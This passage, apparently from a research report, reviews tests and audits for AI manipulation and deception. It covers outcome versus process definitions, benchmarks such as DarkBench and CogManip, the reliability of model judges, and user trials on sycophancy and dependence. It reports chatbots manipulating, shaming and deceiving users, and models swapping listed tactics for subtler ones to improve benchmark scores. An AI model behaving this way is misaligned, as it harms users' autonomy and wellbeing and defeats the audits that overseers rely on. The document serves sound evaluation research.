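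A chatbot passes an outcome test if it pleads with customers to stay so badly that they leave faster. Developers shouldn't take much comfort from that, because the same instructions might work very well when the company upgrades to a more persuasive model.

### Lies for the person's own good

A harm test can also forbid an honest answer. Suppose a man who would benefit from a vaccine asks an assistant about its side effects, and an accurate answer would frighten him into refusing the vaccine, which would leave him worse off. The harm test forbids the accurate answer and permits the assistant to conceal the evidence. If he insists on an answer, a misleading answer may be the only one that passes.

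Tarsney argues that a test based on objective harm would permit, and perhaps require, paternalistic deception. One of his examples is a system that exaggerates the psychological benefits of giving to charity.

Tarsney takes no position on paternalism in general, but he opposes it in AI systems because developers or regulators would have to decide which deceptions were benign. He thinks paternalism is generally unnecessary where such judgements are uncontroversial.

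The endorsement test is meant to avoid this by using the person's own informed judgement, but an example shows its limits. A fitness app's user thinks there is a 20% chance that a week of daily walks will improve her sleep, and the available studies would lead her to say 30%. The app falsely tells her that an improvement is practically certain. She now thinks it is 90% likely and starts walking, which she would have endorsed on reflection anyway.

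Tarsney's definitions of deception and manipulation give different verdicts here:

- **Deception about a question.** The user's estimate was 10 percentage points from her informed estimate and is now 60 points away, so the app has deceived her about sleep.
- **Manipulation of a choice.** The app moved her towards a choice that she would endorse, so it has not manipulated her into walking.

Tarsney's standard as a whole forbids the lie because it examines beliefs as well as choices. His claim to have avoided paternalistic deception therefore holds, but only because the standard examines beliefs. A developer who measured only whether users made choices they would endorse would find nothing wrong with the app.

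Examining beliefs doesn't help when the influence involves no false belief. Irving can sulk without giving Tonya a false belief, so his sulking is neither deceptive nor manipulative by Tarsney's definitions. The standard forbids lying to people for their own good but allows pressuring them towards a good they would choose themselves. It respects Tonya's values more than a harm test does, because it relies on her own judgement of what is good. But it would let a companion app sulk at its users until they went to the gym, as long as they would endorse going.

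Whether an outcome test detects deception also depends on which beliefs it checks. If an assistant tells the worried man that the vaccine has no side effects, his opinion of its overall safety may become more accurate while his beliefs about side effects become less accurate. An auditor who asked only about overall safety would miss the lie. But checking every belief would flag some honest explanations as deceptive. Telling a child that plants take in carbon dioxide and give out oxygen is a good introduction to photosynthesis, but it may make the child more confident that plants never use oxygen, which is false.

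Tarsney's use of "endorse" leaves a smaller gap, because it means to endorse as "rational or otherwise appropriate" in the person's actual circumstances. The woman with the fitness app might realise, once fully informed, that she will exercise only if she overestimates the benefits. She could then consider the overestimate appropriate for her actual self, much as people set their own clocks fast. On that reading, the app's lie would not even be deceptive. Tarsney could prevent this by judging whether a belief is appropriate on the evidence alone.

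### Honest influence that an outcome test forbids

In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, one person persuades another to give a child a nutritious meal, and neither could have known that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Under a test that counts any resulting harm, this would be manipulation. Sound diet advice that leads to an eating disorder would be too.

Counting only harm that the speaker could have foreseen would resolve the allergy case, but the test would still treat some honest mistakes as manipulation. The European Commission similarly excludes harms that result from outside factors a provider could not reasonably foresee or control. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that tracking calories can help one person reach a healthy weight and harm another who is already underweight. If an assistant knows that a user is underweight and still recommends calorie tracking, the harm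 is foreseeable. The advice is careless, perhaps dangerously so, but it would be odd to call it manipulative.

Accurate news can also make someone worse off. A patient asks an assistant to explain a hospital letter, and it tells her, correctly and gently, that her illness is incurable. If nothing can be done and she would have been happier not knowing, the harm test forbids the answer. The endorsement test permits it, because the answer brings her beliefs closer to what the evidence supports.

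The endorsement test is also better for identifying accurate news that misleads. Carroll and colleagues describe someone who wants to stop you from boarding a plane and tells you about real recent crashes. If you stay at home and have a pleasant weekend, the stories pass a harm test. But they count as manipulative under the endorsement test if you would have flown after reading the accident statistics.

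An outcome test typically gives a false positive when someone argues fairly for what turns out to be the weaker side. Suppose a student thinks it 70% likely that free trade makes countries richer overall, and years of study would raise that to 90%. She asks an assistant for the best objection. It accurately describes towns that lost their factories and never recovered, and her confidence falls to 50%. By Tarsney's definition, the assistant has deceived her about free trade, even though it told the truth and did what she asked, as good teachers often do.

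One solution is to apply the test to the whole conversation. Tarsney uses "statement" for linguistic output of any length, so an objection followed by the best replies could pass even if the objection alone would fail. But the student may have asked only for the objection, and she may stop reading after it.

The mistake also matters less if the penalty is mild. Tarsney mainly proposes that separate AI systems add relevant context to potentially misleading material, on the principle that the answer to harmful speech is more speech. He doesn't propose banning all such material. A note mentioning the replies to the objection would do the student little harm, whereas a ban would deprive her of the argument.

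### Tarsney's charge against process tests

Tarsney replies that process tests make worse mistakes, because a rule against bypassing deliberation forbids giving people trustworthy advice that they accept without deliberating, or using intuitions and heuristics to lead them to wise choices. He thinks it matters where people end up, not whether they deliberated on the way.

This is a strong objection to bypass tests, but it doesn't show that we need an outcome test. Klenk makes the same complaint but responds with the indifference account, which is also a process test. Testimony isn't a problem for a trickery account either, since believing a reliable source isn't a mistake.

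Because Tarsney's test ignores process, it can also miss manipulation by a trusted assistant. An assistant whose users follow its advice without thinking hardly needs to manipulate them, and it rightly passes an outcome test as long as the advice is good. But it would also pass if it had won that trust by making its users doubt their own judgement, provided they would still endorse each choice it recommended. Tarsney could object that people would not endorse relying on the assistant so heavily, but to detect the problem he would have to treat reliance as a choice and test it separately.

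### Ten cases under four tests

The table compares the main kinds of test. The bypass test, in its broad version here, forbids any influence that doesn't work by getting people to weigh reasons. The trickery-or-pressure test forbids attempts to trick or pressure people. It judges people's states of mind by the facts but excuses honest mistakes. The harm test depends on what happened to the person. The endorsement test is Tarsney's and covers both deception and manipulation.

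| Case | Bypass | Trickery or pressure | Harm | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janice's father makes her feel so guilty that she gives up a trip she would have enjoyed | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids, if she would choose to go on reflection |
| A user believes an assistant's correct answer about a tablet without deliberating | Forbids | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Irving sulks until Tonya decides not to return to her abusive partner | Forbids | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
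| A health assistant shames a user over an ordinary meal, and the user gets healthier | Forbids | Forbids | Permits | Permits the effect on the choice, but may forbid the effect on beliefs |
| A coach exaggerates the benefits of exercise, and the client gets fitter | Permits | Forbids | Permits | Forbids as deception, but not as manipulation |
| A carmaker mentions its own safety award but not its rival's better one, and the buyer never has an accident | Permits | Forbids | Permits | Forbids, if buyers would prefer the rival's car after learning of both |
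| A surgeon mentions only the 90% survival rate, and the operation succeeds | Forbids | Forbids, if the surgeon is trying to make the risk seem smaller than it is | Permits | Permits, if patients who saw both figures would agree and would judge the risk similarly |
| Sound diet advice leads to an eating disorder | Permits | Permits | Forbids | Permits, if the advice tends to help |
| An assistant gives a student a fair objection to a view that long study would support | Permits | Permits | Permits | Forbids as deception |
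| A fraudster poses as a child in distress, and the parent isn't fooled | Forbids, if it covers attempts | Forbids | Permits | Forbids, if the message tends to fool parents |

Most of these cases are in the report because they are difficult, so the tests disagree far less often in ordinary conversation than they do in the table.

The tests disagree about the exaggerating coach and the carmaker, but not along process and outcome lines. The bypass test permits both because the client and the buyer still deliberate, though with bad or incomplete information. The harm test permits both because nobody got hurt. The trickery and endorsement tests forbid both because each depends on whether people's beliefs match the evidence. In such cases, replacing a trickery test with an endorsement test would change fewer verdicts than replacing it with a bypass test.

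Unlike the other tests, the endorsement test requires us to know what patients in the surgeon's case would decide after seeing both figures. We can't learn this by examining the surgeon's words or the patient's recovery, and some patients might keep changing their minds.

The trickery-or-pressure and endorsement tests can give different verdicts on shame and sulking. Tarsney has a partial answer to the shaming message. If it convinces users that ordering the meal was shameful, and they would reject that belief on reflection, it has deceived them about a moral question. But the message might make them feel bad without changing their opinion of the meal, and Irving's sulking need not change Tonya's opinion of anything. The endorsement test forbids such pressure when it pushes people towards choices they would reject, as with Janice, and permits it when it pushes them towards choices they would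 endorse. To rule out the pressure in both cases, a designer has to prohibit the pressure itself.

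## Can auditors detect manipulation by looking for listed techniques?

A company that forbids its chatbot to sulk, shame or exaggerate has to find out whether the chatbot does these things anyway. The obvious way is to list the forbidden techniques and look for them in conversations. Such an audit is a process test, but it doesn't require anyone to establish what the model intended or what happened to the user afterwards. It usually goes like this:

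1. Write a list of techniques, such as guilt appeals and false urgency.
2. Define each technique, with examples that count and examples that don't. "Only two seats left" creates false urgency if there are forty seats left, but it is useful information if there are two.
3. Collect conversations, either with real people or with a second language model that plays the user.
4. Ask people or a language model to label the conversations. Researchers call a model that does this a *judge*.
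5. Have several raters label the same sample independently, and check how well they agree.
6. Report how often each technique appeared.

The result measures the model's propensity, meaning how often it uses manipulative cues, and not how far those cues change anyone's mind.

### A list to work from

El-Sayed and colleagues built their list by reviewing research in fields from psychology to human–robot interaction and holding workshops with academics. It groups 37 features of AI models under six mechanisms of persuasion, which they rank by the risk of process harm.

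| Mechanism | Some of its features | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Fake expertise, pretending to be human | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Gaslighting, threats, fearmongering, pressure to conform, unfounded guarantees | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | Using "I", having a human name, simulating emotion | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Politeness, flattery, mirroring the user, claiming shared interests | Intermediate |
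| Alteration of the choice environment | Defaults, anchoring, decoy options, cherry-picking | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Remembering the user, adapting to their views, mood or psychological profile | Lower |

Many of the 37 features are on the list because they can make any message more persuasive, including an honest one, so an auditor shouldn't treat them all as offences. For example, an assistant might personalise its advice by remembering a user's history of burnout and giving them good reasons to take a break. El-Sayed and colleagues count this as rational persuasion. The features in the top two rows are much closer to a list of forbidden techniques. The health assistant's shaming message falls in these rows because stimulating negative emotions is one of the manipulative strategies.

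El-Sayed and colleagues give five reasons for concentrating on process:

- **The nature of the interaction.** Conversation lets a chatbot adapt its persuasion and spread it over time.
- **Consensus.** People agree more widely that manipulative methods are harmful than that particular outcomes are.
- **Tractability.** Many things besides the chatbot affect how a user's life goes, so developers can act on methods sooner than on outcomes.
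- **Double impact.** Preventing manipulative methods should also prevent many of the bad outcomes they lead to.
- **Neglect.** Technology companies have mainly tried to govern outcomes, for instance through policies against content that may encourage self-harm.

For an auditor, the strongest reason to look for listed techniques is that it is tractable, since an auditor can read a conversation but can't observe what happens to the user afterward. The argument that this approach is neglected dates from 2024 and has weakened since, because researchers have built several tests for manipulative techniques. Agreement about which techniques are wrong helps less than it seems to, because raters can disagree about whether a particular reply is gaslighting even though nearly everyone condemns gaslighting.

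### What three benchmarks found

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a standard set of test cases for comparing models. It contains 660 prompts designed to provoke six "dark patterns", the paper's term for manipulative techniques that influence users' behaviour. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues put each prompt to 14 models, all from 2024 or earlier, and had three language models judge every reply. On average, the replies showed the pattern being tested 48% of the time, ranging from 30% to 61% across models. The most common pattern, at 79%, was "sneaking", or changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it. The least common was sycophancy, at 13%.

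The researchers designed the prompts to bring out bad behaviour, so these rates don't estimate how often the models manipulate people in ordinary use. One of the six categories covers harmful output in general, such as a story that the user could spread as misinformation. That isn't really manipulation of the user, so an auditor who wants to measure manipulation should report the category separately, even though leaving it out would lower the average only to about 47%.

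Longer conversations give a model more chances to use pressure. In *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had eight models try to persuade a simulated person in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models had 472 unethical goals, such as financial scams, and 100 neutral ones. The researchers recorded whether each model refused, and if it didn't, a judge checked the conversation for 15 unethical tactics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the unethical tasks but used unethical tactics heavily in the ones it accepted.

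A company could therefore report either a reassuring refusal rate or a worrying rate of manipulative tactics for the same model. The tactic scores are also hard to compare between models, since each model's score covers only the tasks it didn't refuse. The neutral tasks may matter more to an ordinary developer. Models with information about the other person's vulnerabilities used it to adapt their tactics even when the goal was harmless, so blocking harmful goals would not be enough to prevent manipulation.

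*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4. Each of the 13 models went through 1,000 scenarios, with GPT-4o playing a user who wanted help with something such as a purchase, a life decision or a personal problem. The tested model received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, and wrote out private reasoning before each of its four replies. A judge read the reasoning and the replies, and scored 15 strategies from 0 to 10.

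Four models averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150, significantly more than the other nine. All four scored highly on a leaderboard of general ability. GPT-5.4 was just as capable by that measure but scored lower for manipulation, which suggests that a more capable model isn't necessarily more manipulative.

The total scores are weaker evidence of how manipulative the models are, because the set-up produced some of what the judge found. Yue and colleagues told the assistants never to mention their hidden goals, and one of the three most common strategies was pretending to be neutral while pursuing a goal. They also told the judge not to give zeros lightly and said that a single extra empathetic sentence could count if the assistant had planned it as a tactic.

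### When is a misstatement worth counting?

Auditors can at least write such choices down. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Microsoft that helps an auditor turn a broad concern into a reported rate. A language model drafts a definition of the behaviour and the scoring rules, and researchers edit both. The system then generates test cases, runs conversations between the audited model and a simulated user, and has a judge score them. A written specification records every choice.

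One example is an audit for deception that counts a misstatement only if correcting it would plausibly make a real difference to what the user understands, relies on or decides. Suppose an assistant tells a builder that a plan "is approved" when the file says that approval depends on a safety review. This misstatement counts because the builder might start work before the review. Misspelling the reviewing officer's name probably wouldn't count. The audit's judge checks statements against the documents and other facts supplied for the audit, not against its own knowledge of the world.

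This rule adds the user's decisions to what a process test considers, although the judge only predicts the effect of a correction and nobody measures it. The rule should prevent many trivial findings, but it doesn't help with pressure such as sulking, which can involve no misstatement.

Fogliato and colleagues then audited GPT-5.5 in 120 conversations and varied their own choices.

| Choice | Conversations that passed |
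|---|---|
| Original settings, with GPT-5.5 as judge and Grok 4.3 as the simulated user | 82% |
| Same settings, with newly generated conversations | 82–87% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | 80% |
| Grok 4.3 as judge | 95% |
| GPT-5.5 as the simulated user | Over 90% |
| Judge flags anything plausible | About 80% |
| Judge flags only unambiguous evidence | Over 90% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 passed almost the same share of the 120 conversations but disagreed about 26 of them. At least one of the two flagged 36 conversations, and both flagged only ten of those. Opus more often flagged mild concessions that the assistant made under pressure from the user, while GPT-5.5 more often flagged literal factual errors.

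The choice of judge also changed which model came out best. As judges, GPT-5.5 passed 82% of its own conversations and 64% of Opus's, while Opus passed 97% of its own and 80% of GPT-5.5's. A company that chose the judge after seeing these results could decide which model ranked first. Kran and colleagues found that the Gemini judge was more lenient than the other judges when Gemini models promoted their own brand. Fogliato and colleagues recommend treating a gap between two models as decisive only if it exceeds the shifts that other reasonable choices would cause.

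### Do people and judges agree?

A judge's labels are useful only if they match those of careful people, who don't always agree with each other. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, ran into both problems when they designed an interface that shows users which tactics a chatbot is using. They wanted software to detect the tactics from the text. In a pilot, two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.35 and 0.49. Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. A language model's agreement with the researchers was between 0.01 and 0.11, barely better than chance.

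Smith and colleagues gave up on detecting manipulation and took the labels from the manipulative chatbot itself. Before each reply, the chatbot chose whether to use one of 17 tactics, and the interface showed the user this choice, highlighted the relevant words and explained how they might work. In the main experiment, 488 people asked the chatbot for advice while it pursued a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone towards risky financial decisions. People's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards its goal without the interface and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction.

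This is encouraging evidence that warnings can protect people, but a real company's chatbot may not announce its tactics. The interface also opened with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. The other group didn't see this notice, so we can't tell how much of the protection came from the specific labels and how much from the general warning.

Yue and colleagues had people label 1,680 of their conversations and found a correlation of 0.459 between the judge's scores and the human ones, after adjusting for how generously each rater scored. The judge's scores therefore account for only about a fifth of the variation in people's scores (0.459² ≈ 0.21), though Yue and colleagues describe the result as strong evidence that the judge is reliable. A correlation of this size may be enough to compare averages over a thousand conversations, but not to decide whether a particular conversation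 was manipulative.

Liu and colleagues report a much better figure for their judge. People who checked its assessments found 92.6% of them accurate. However, reviewers may accept a verdict even if they would have labelled the conversation differently themselves. A judge can also easily reach a high percentage when what it is looking for is rare.

### When manipulation is rare

Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 replies are manipulative. A judge catches 90% of the manipulative replies and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

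| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Acceptable | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flagged replies, or 27%, are manipulative. The judge wrongly flags 5% of acceptable replies, a fairly low rate, but acceptable replies are so common that these errors outnumber all the manipulative replies.

If half of the 1,000 replies were manipulative, the same judge would flag 450 of them and only 25 acceptable replies, so about 95% of its flags would be correct. A judge can therefore do very well on a benchmark designed to provoke manipulation and still produce mostly false alarms on ordinary conversations.

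This problem doesn't show up in overall accuracy. The judge in the table labels 949 replies (94.9%) correctly, but a judge that never flagged anything would score 98%. Kappa is more informative because it corrects for agreement expected by chance. The judge flags 6.7% of replies and 2% are manipulative, so random labelling at those rates would match the truth 0.067 × 0.02 + 0.933 × 0.98 = 91.6% of the time. Kappa is then (0.949 − 0.916) ÷ (1 − 0.916), or about 0.4.

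An auditor who knows the judge's error rates can correct the overall figure:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the correction gives (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, the true rate. But when manipulation is rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. If the auditor assumed a false-alarm rate of 6% instead of 5%, the estimate would fall to 0.8%, less than half the true rate.

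People could review the flagged replies. If they had the same error rates as the judge and made their mistakes independently, they would keep about 16 of the 18 manipulative replies and only two or three of the 49 false alarms. In practice, they would probably do worse, because they are likely to misjudge the same ambiguous replies that the judge did.

A noisy judge is more useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot. If an update raised the true rate of manipulation from 2% to 6%, the judge's flagged rate would rise from 6.7% to 10.1%. The company would see that something had gone wrong, even though many individual flags were mistaken. This works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate for both versions. If the update made the chatbot more emotional in harmless ways, for example, the judge might mistake this for manipulation and flag more harmless conversations than before.

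### A guilt trip or a fair reminder?

Some errors come from the list itself, because the same words can help one user and manipulate another. "Your sister is counting on you" is a fair reminder when a man has promised to drive his sister to hospital and asks a chatbot whether he can skip it to watch football. It is a guilt trip when an airline's chatbot says it to a man who is ill and wants a refund for his flight to her wedding.

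The best answer is to show raters the earlier messages, the relevant facts and the company's instructions to the chatbot. They can then judge separately whether the reply appeals to guilt and whether guilt is relevant to the decision. Raters will probably find the first question easier. The second requires the kind of judgement that trickery accounts call for, so auditors who use a list still need a theory of manipulation.

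Context can extend over months, as it did for the widower who stopped calling his sister. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) points out that the friendly cues that make a chatbot helpful can also deceive people. The paper proposes that auditors monitor interactions over time instead of examining "static screenshots". Auditors would then need long-term access to users' private conversations, so the company would need users' consent.

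### Techniques that aren't on the list

A list of techniques can help auditors detect some manipulation, but it will miss other kinds. Klenk makes a similar point about definitions of manipulation, comparing them to a searchlight that shows some things and leaves others in the dark. El-Sayed and colleagues say that an exhaustive list is infeasible, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that models may use tactics beyond the 15 on their list. DarkBench has no category for nagging or "confirmshaming" (making people feel ashamed of declining an offer), so a language-learning chatbot that did both could still get a good score.

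Auditors can revise their lists as they learn more. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest asking testers to provoke manipulative behaviour and giving users a way to report it. An "other" category would also let raters record influence that seems manipulative but fits no definition. If auditors keep old conversations and relabel them whenever the list changes, they can tell whether a rise in the reported rate comes from a change in the chatbot or in the list.

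Longer lists catch more manipulation but also produce more false alarms. Fogliato and colleagues show that if a judge wrongly detects each of *k* techniques with probability *α*, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation is 1 − (1 − *α*)^*k*. With an error rate of just 1% per technique, a list of 15 would wrongly flag 14% of innocent conversations, and a list of all 37 features in El-Sayed and colleagues' map would flag 31%. Real errors may overlap, which would lower these rates, but an auditor who adds a technique should still check how many false alarms it causes.

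A more serious problem arises when developers use the list to train a model. Kran and colleagues suggest using DarkBench this way to remove dark patterns from current models. This could make chatbots better, but a model might learn to replace the listed techniques with others. Its score would then improve while its users were no better off, and the benchmark would no longer show whether training had worked.

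Yue and colleagues found a possible example of this in 13,000 conversations. No model flatly denied facts the user had described or stubbornly defended an error after the user pointed it out, but the models did use subtler methods, such as redefining terms to play down a risk or blaming a problem on the user's sensitivity. The researchers think safety training probably penalised the blatant forms, but didn't test this.

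In another experiment, Yue and colleagues instructed DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy. Its scores for encouraging dependence and for emotional blackmail fell by 1.41 and 1.03 points, but its scores rose for four other strategies, including obfuscation and tactical deception. They suggest that the increase may reflect cautious wording more than harmful manipulation. The experiment also changed the model's instructions, not its training, so it is only weak evidence that a model will replace one technique with another. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant, which switched from lying to steering users away from booking, is a better example.

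Developers could test for substitution by training a model against ten manipulation techniques and keeping another five for evaluation. If the ten become rarer and the five become more common, the model has probably changed its methods without becoming less manipulative. An outside auditor could keep the five secret and replace them once a developer has had time to work them out. Raters who also apply a general definition of manipulation might notice techniques missing from both lists.

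### A verdict before release

Despite these problems, a company can use a list to get the verdict it needs before release, and it can repeat the audit after every update. The result also shows engineers what to fix. If a new version invents deadlines three times as often as the old one, engineers can read those conversations and look for the cause, whereas a rise in customer complaints might have many explanations.

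A good result before release is weaker evidence than a bad one. Fogliato and colleagues warn that the rate of manipulation found in an audit applies only to the kinds of conversation the audit generated, and that generating more of those conversations doesn't show how the model will behave with real users. A company has good reason to delay releasing a chatbot that often gaslights simulated customers, but a chatbot that never does so may still gaslight real ones, because the simulated customers may not have given it a reason to.

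## Can auditors detect manipulation by measuring effects on users?

A chatbot could avoid every listed technique and still leave people with beliefs or choices they would reject on reflection. To find out whether it does, an auditor has to study the users. Tarsney describes the most direct way to do this, which compares three measurements:

1. what people believe or choose before they use the system;
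2. what they believe or choose afterwards;
3. what they endorse once they have had the relevant information and time to think, or the nearest approximation that researchers can manage.

Suppose a bank's chatbot raises customers' average rating of a savings account from 40 to 55 out of 100. This increase shows that the chatbot influenced them. If customers would rate the account 60 after studying its terms and rival accounts, the chatbot brought them closer to their informed opinion, but if they would rate it 30, the chatbot misled them.

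Most persuasion trials make only the first two measurements. The political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues, for example, measured how much chatbots changed people's opinions but not whether those people would have endorsed the change. Such trials measure a model's efficacy, which is how much contact with it changes beliefs or behaviour compared with a baseline.

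The third measurement is hard to make well. If the bank's customers study the terms after talking to the chatbot, it may have influenced how they read them. An auditor could give the terms to a separate, randomly chosen group who never used the chatbot, but would learn only the average informed opinion. Suppose the chatbot raises two customers' ratings from 40 to 60, but if they studied the terms without its influence, one would give 60 and the other 20. Their average informed rating is 40, so the chatbot seems to have misled customers in general, when it misled only one and helped the other.

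### Handing the work to another AI system

Tarsney would like evaluators to publish scores based on these comparisons and developers to train models on them, but considers the full design "not remotely realistic to do at scale". Testing one model on enough people and questions would take thousands of hours of human work. The results also might not apply to the many customised versions of the model that companies and campaigns can cheaply make.

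Tarsney proposes automating the work with *defensive systems*, the separate AI systems that would add context to misleading material and track which models and organisations regularly mislead people. To train one, researchers could study what people conclude after a long inquiry, then reward the system for comments that move readers towards those conclusions. Such studies would be expensive, but would be needed only about once per generation of AI systems. Alternatively, people could investigate a sample of statements themselves and score the system's comments on them.

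Tarsney would also require AI-generated content to carry a record of the model version, the prompt and the full unedited output. An auditor could then see whether a campaign had asked for a misleading message or quoted an honest one selectively.

Defensive systems would save most of the cost. But they predict effects without measuring them, so someone would still have to check the predictions against effects on real people from time to time. Tarsney acknowledges that the systems would also need to be accurate and politically neutral, and suggests collecting the human feedback from a random sample of the population.

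### Compared with what?

In a trial, the baseline is usually a comparison group, and the choice of group can determine the result. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a ninth discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of the first eight groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 60% of the hobby group.

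People who had followed the personal advice were more likely to say that it made them feel better. But people who followed advice about hobbies reported the same benefit, and the two kinds of conversation led to similar well-being at the follow-up. Without the hobby group for comparison, the first result would have looked like evidence that personal advice from AI helps. Since everyone talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

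*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial that compared three weeks of using the companion app Replika with three weeks of playing word games. This is a better comparison for someone deciding whether to use the app, but it can't isolate the effect of any one feature.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, to isolate the effect of affirming people's views. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about situations in which agreement might be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

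At the end of the study, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who had used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by other people, with a gap of 0.13 points compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Their preference for taking personal problems to friends and family rather than the chatbot was 0.37 points weaker than the neutral group's. They didn't spend less time with others, and the two groups did not differ in mood or intellectual humility.

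The effects are small, and the baseline makes them hard to apply to products. The underlying model, GPT-4o, tended to affirm users, so Ibrahim and colleagues had to remove affirming language from the neutral chatbot's replies in a second step. The trial therefore compares a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that few people use. It also lacks Tarsney's third measurement, and some participants might have concluded on reflection that the chatbot gave better advice than their friends.

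### Effects that take weeks to appear

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a short audit could miss. The researchers assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to strongly *relationship-seeking*. Relationship-seeking behavior included joking, simulating emotion and showing a personal interest in the user.

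In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points higher for engagement, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to four points. But attachment grew, with people feeling sadder each week when their conversations ended. This sadness was greater and rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Those versions also raised people's interest in future AI companionship by about six points, but produced no detectable benefit to their emotional or social health.

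A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation. A month later, the relationship-seeking versions had made no detectable difference to participants' interest in AI companionship, so an audit based on single conversations could have missed the effect. Testing only the extreme versions would also have understated it, because attachment was greatest with a moderately relationship-seeking version.

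Four weeks is still short compared with the six months over which the widower stopped calling his sister. An auditor could follow users for longer without assigning them to groups, but the results would be harder to interpret. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, found that people who used a chatbot more each day over four weeks were lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation but not how much participants used it, so loneliness may have caused some of the heavier use.

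### Small groups and rare harms

Averages can hide harm to a few people, so Kirk and colleagues looked at each person's ratings over time. They found that 23% grew sadder about parting from the AI while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of developing dependency. They estimated that relationship-seeking versions would produce one extra case for every 23 users. The evidence for this is modest because it comes from a one-sided test (p = 0.025), and a two-sided test would have put the result right at the usual 5% threshold.

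Auditors also have to distinguish harm caused by the AI system from harm that would have happened anyway. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, about 6–8% of people in every group developed clinically significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or became noticeably worse, whether they had discussed their problems or their hobbies.

Suppose 10% of people who use a plain chatbot feel much worse after a month, and an auditor wants to know whether a new version raises this to 12%. The standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

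*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) ÷ (0.12 − 0.10)²

This comes to 7.84 × 0.1956 ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,800 people per group. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the versions are equally safe, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people.

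| Rise in the bad outcome | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| From 10% to 15% | 700 |
| From 10% to 12% | 3,800 |
| From 10% to 11% | 14,700 |
| From 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |

If Luettgau and colleagues' nine groups were about equal in size, the hobby group had roughly 250 people. By the same method, the trial could reliably have detected only a rise of about five percentage points or more in such symptoms. Its finding of no difference is reassuring about common harms but can't rule out harm to one user in a hundred.

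Studying vulnerable people separately would greatly reduce the number of participants an auditor needs. Suppose a chatbot raises the rate of the bad outcome from 10% to 30% among the most vulnerable 5% of users and doesn't affect anyone else. Across all users, the rate rises from 10% to 11%, so the auditor needs 14,700 people per group. If the auditor recruited only vulnerable users, about 60 per group would be enough.

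The auditor would have to predict who was vulnerable, though, and might be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophantic AI did not have larger effects on people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. A trial on vulnerable people would also deliberately expose them to a chatbot that the auditor suspected of harming them.

### Trials that are safer than the product

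Researchers have to protect their volunteers, which can make a trial less informative about the product on sale. Luettgau and colleagues used software to check every reply and replace any that seemed harmful. Only 0.09% of replies contained potentially harmful advice, but 22 participants would have seen at least one without the check. The trial therefore measured the effects of a safer system than GPT-4o alone.

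Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, faced the same problem in a study of relationship advice. In a two-day pilot, they saw the model sometimes intensify the emotional content of conversations, so they changed its instructions to prevent this before running the main five-day trial with 992 people. This was clearly the right decision, but an auditor would have wanted to know how the original behaviour affected users.

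### Evidence from ordinary use

Harm that researchers could not ethically cause may already be happening in ordinary conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had language models classify the conversations and summarise common patterns.

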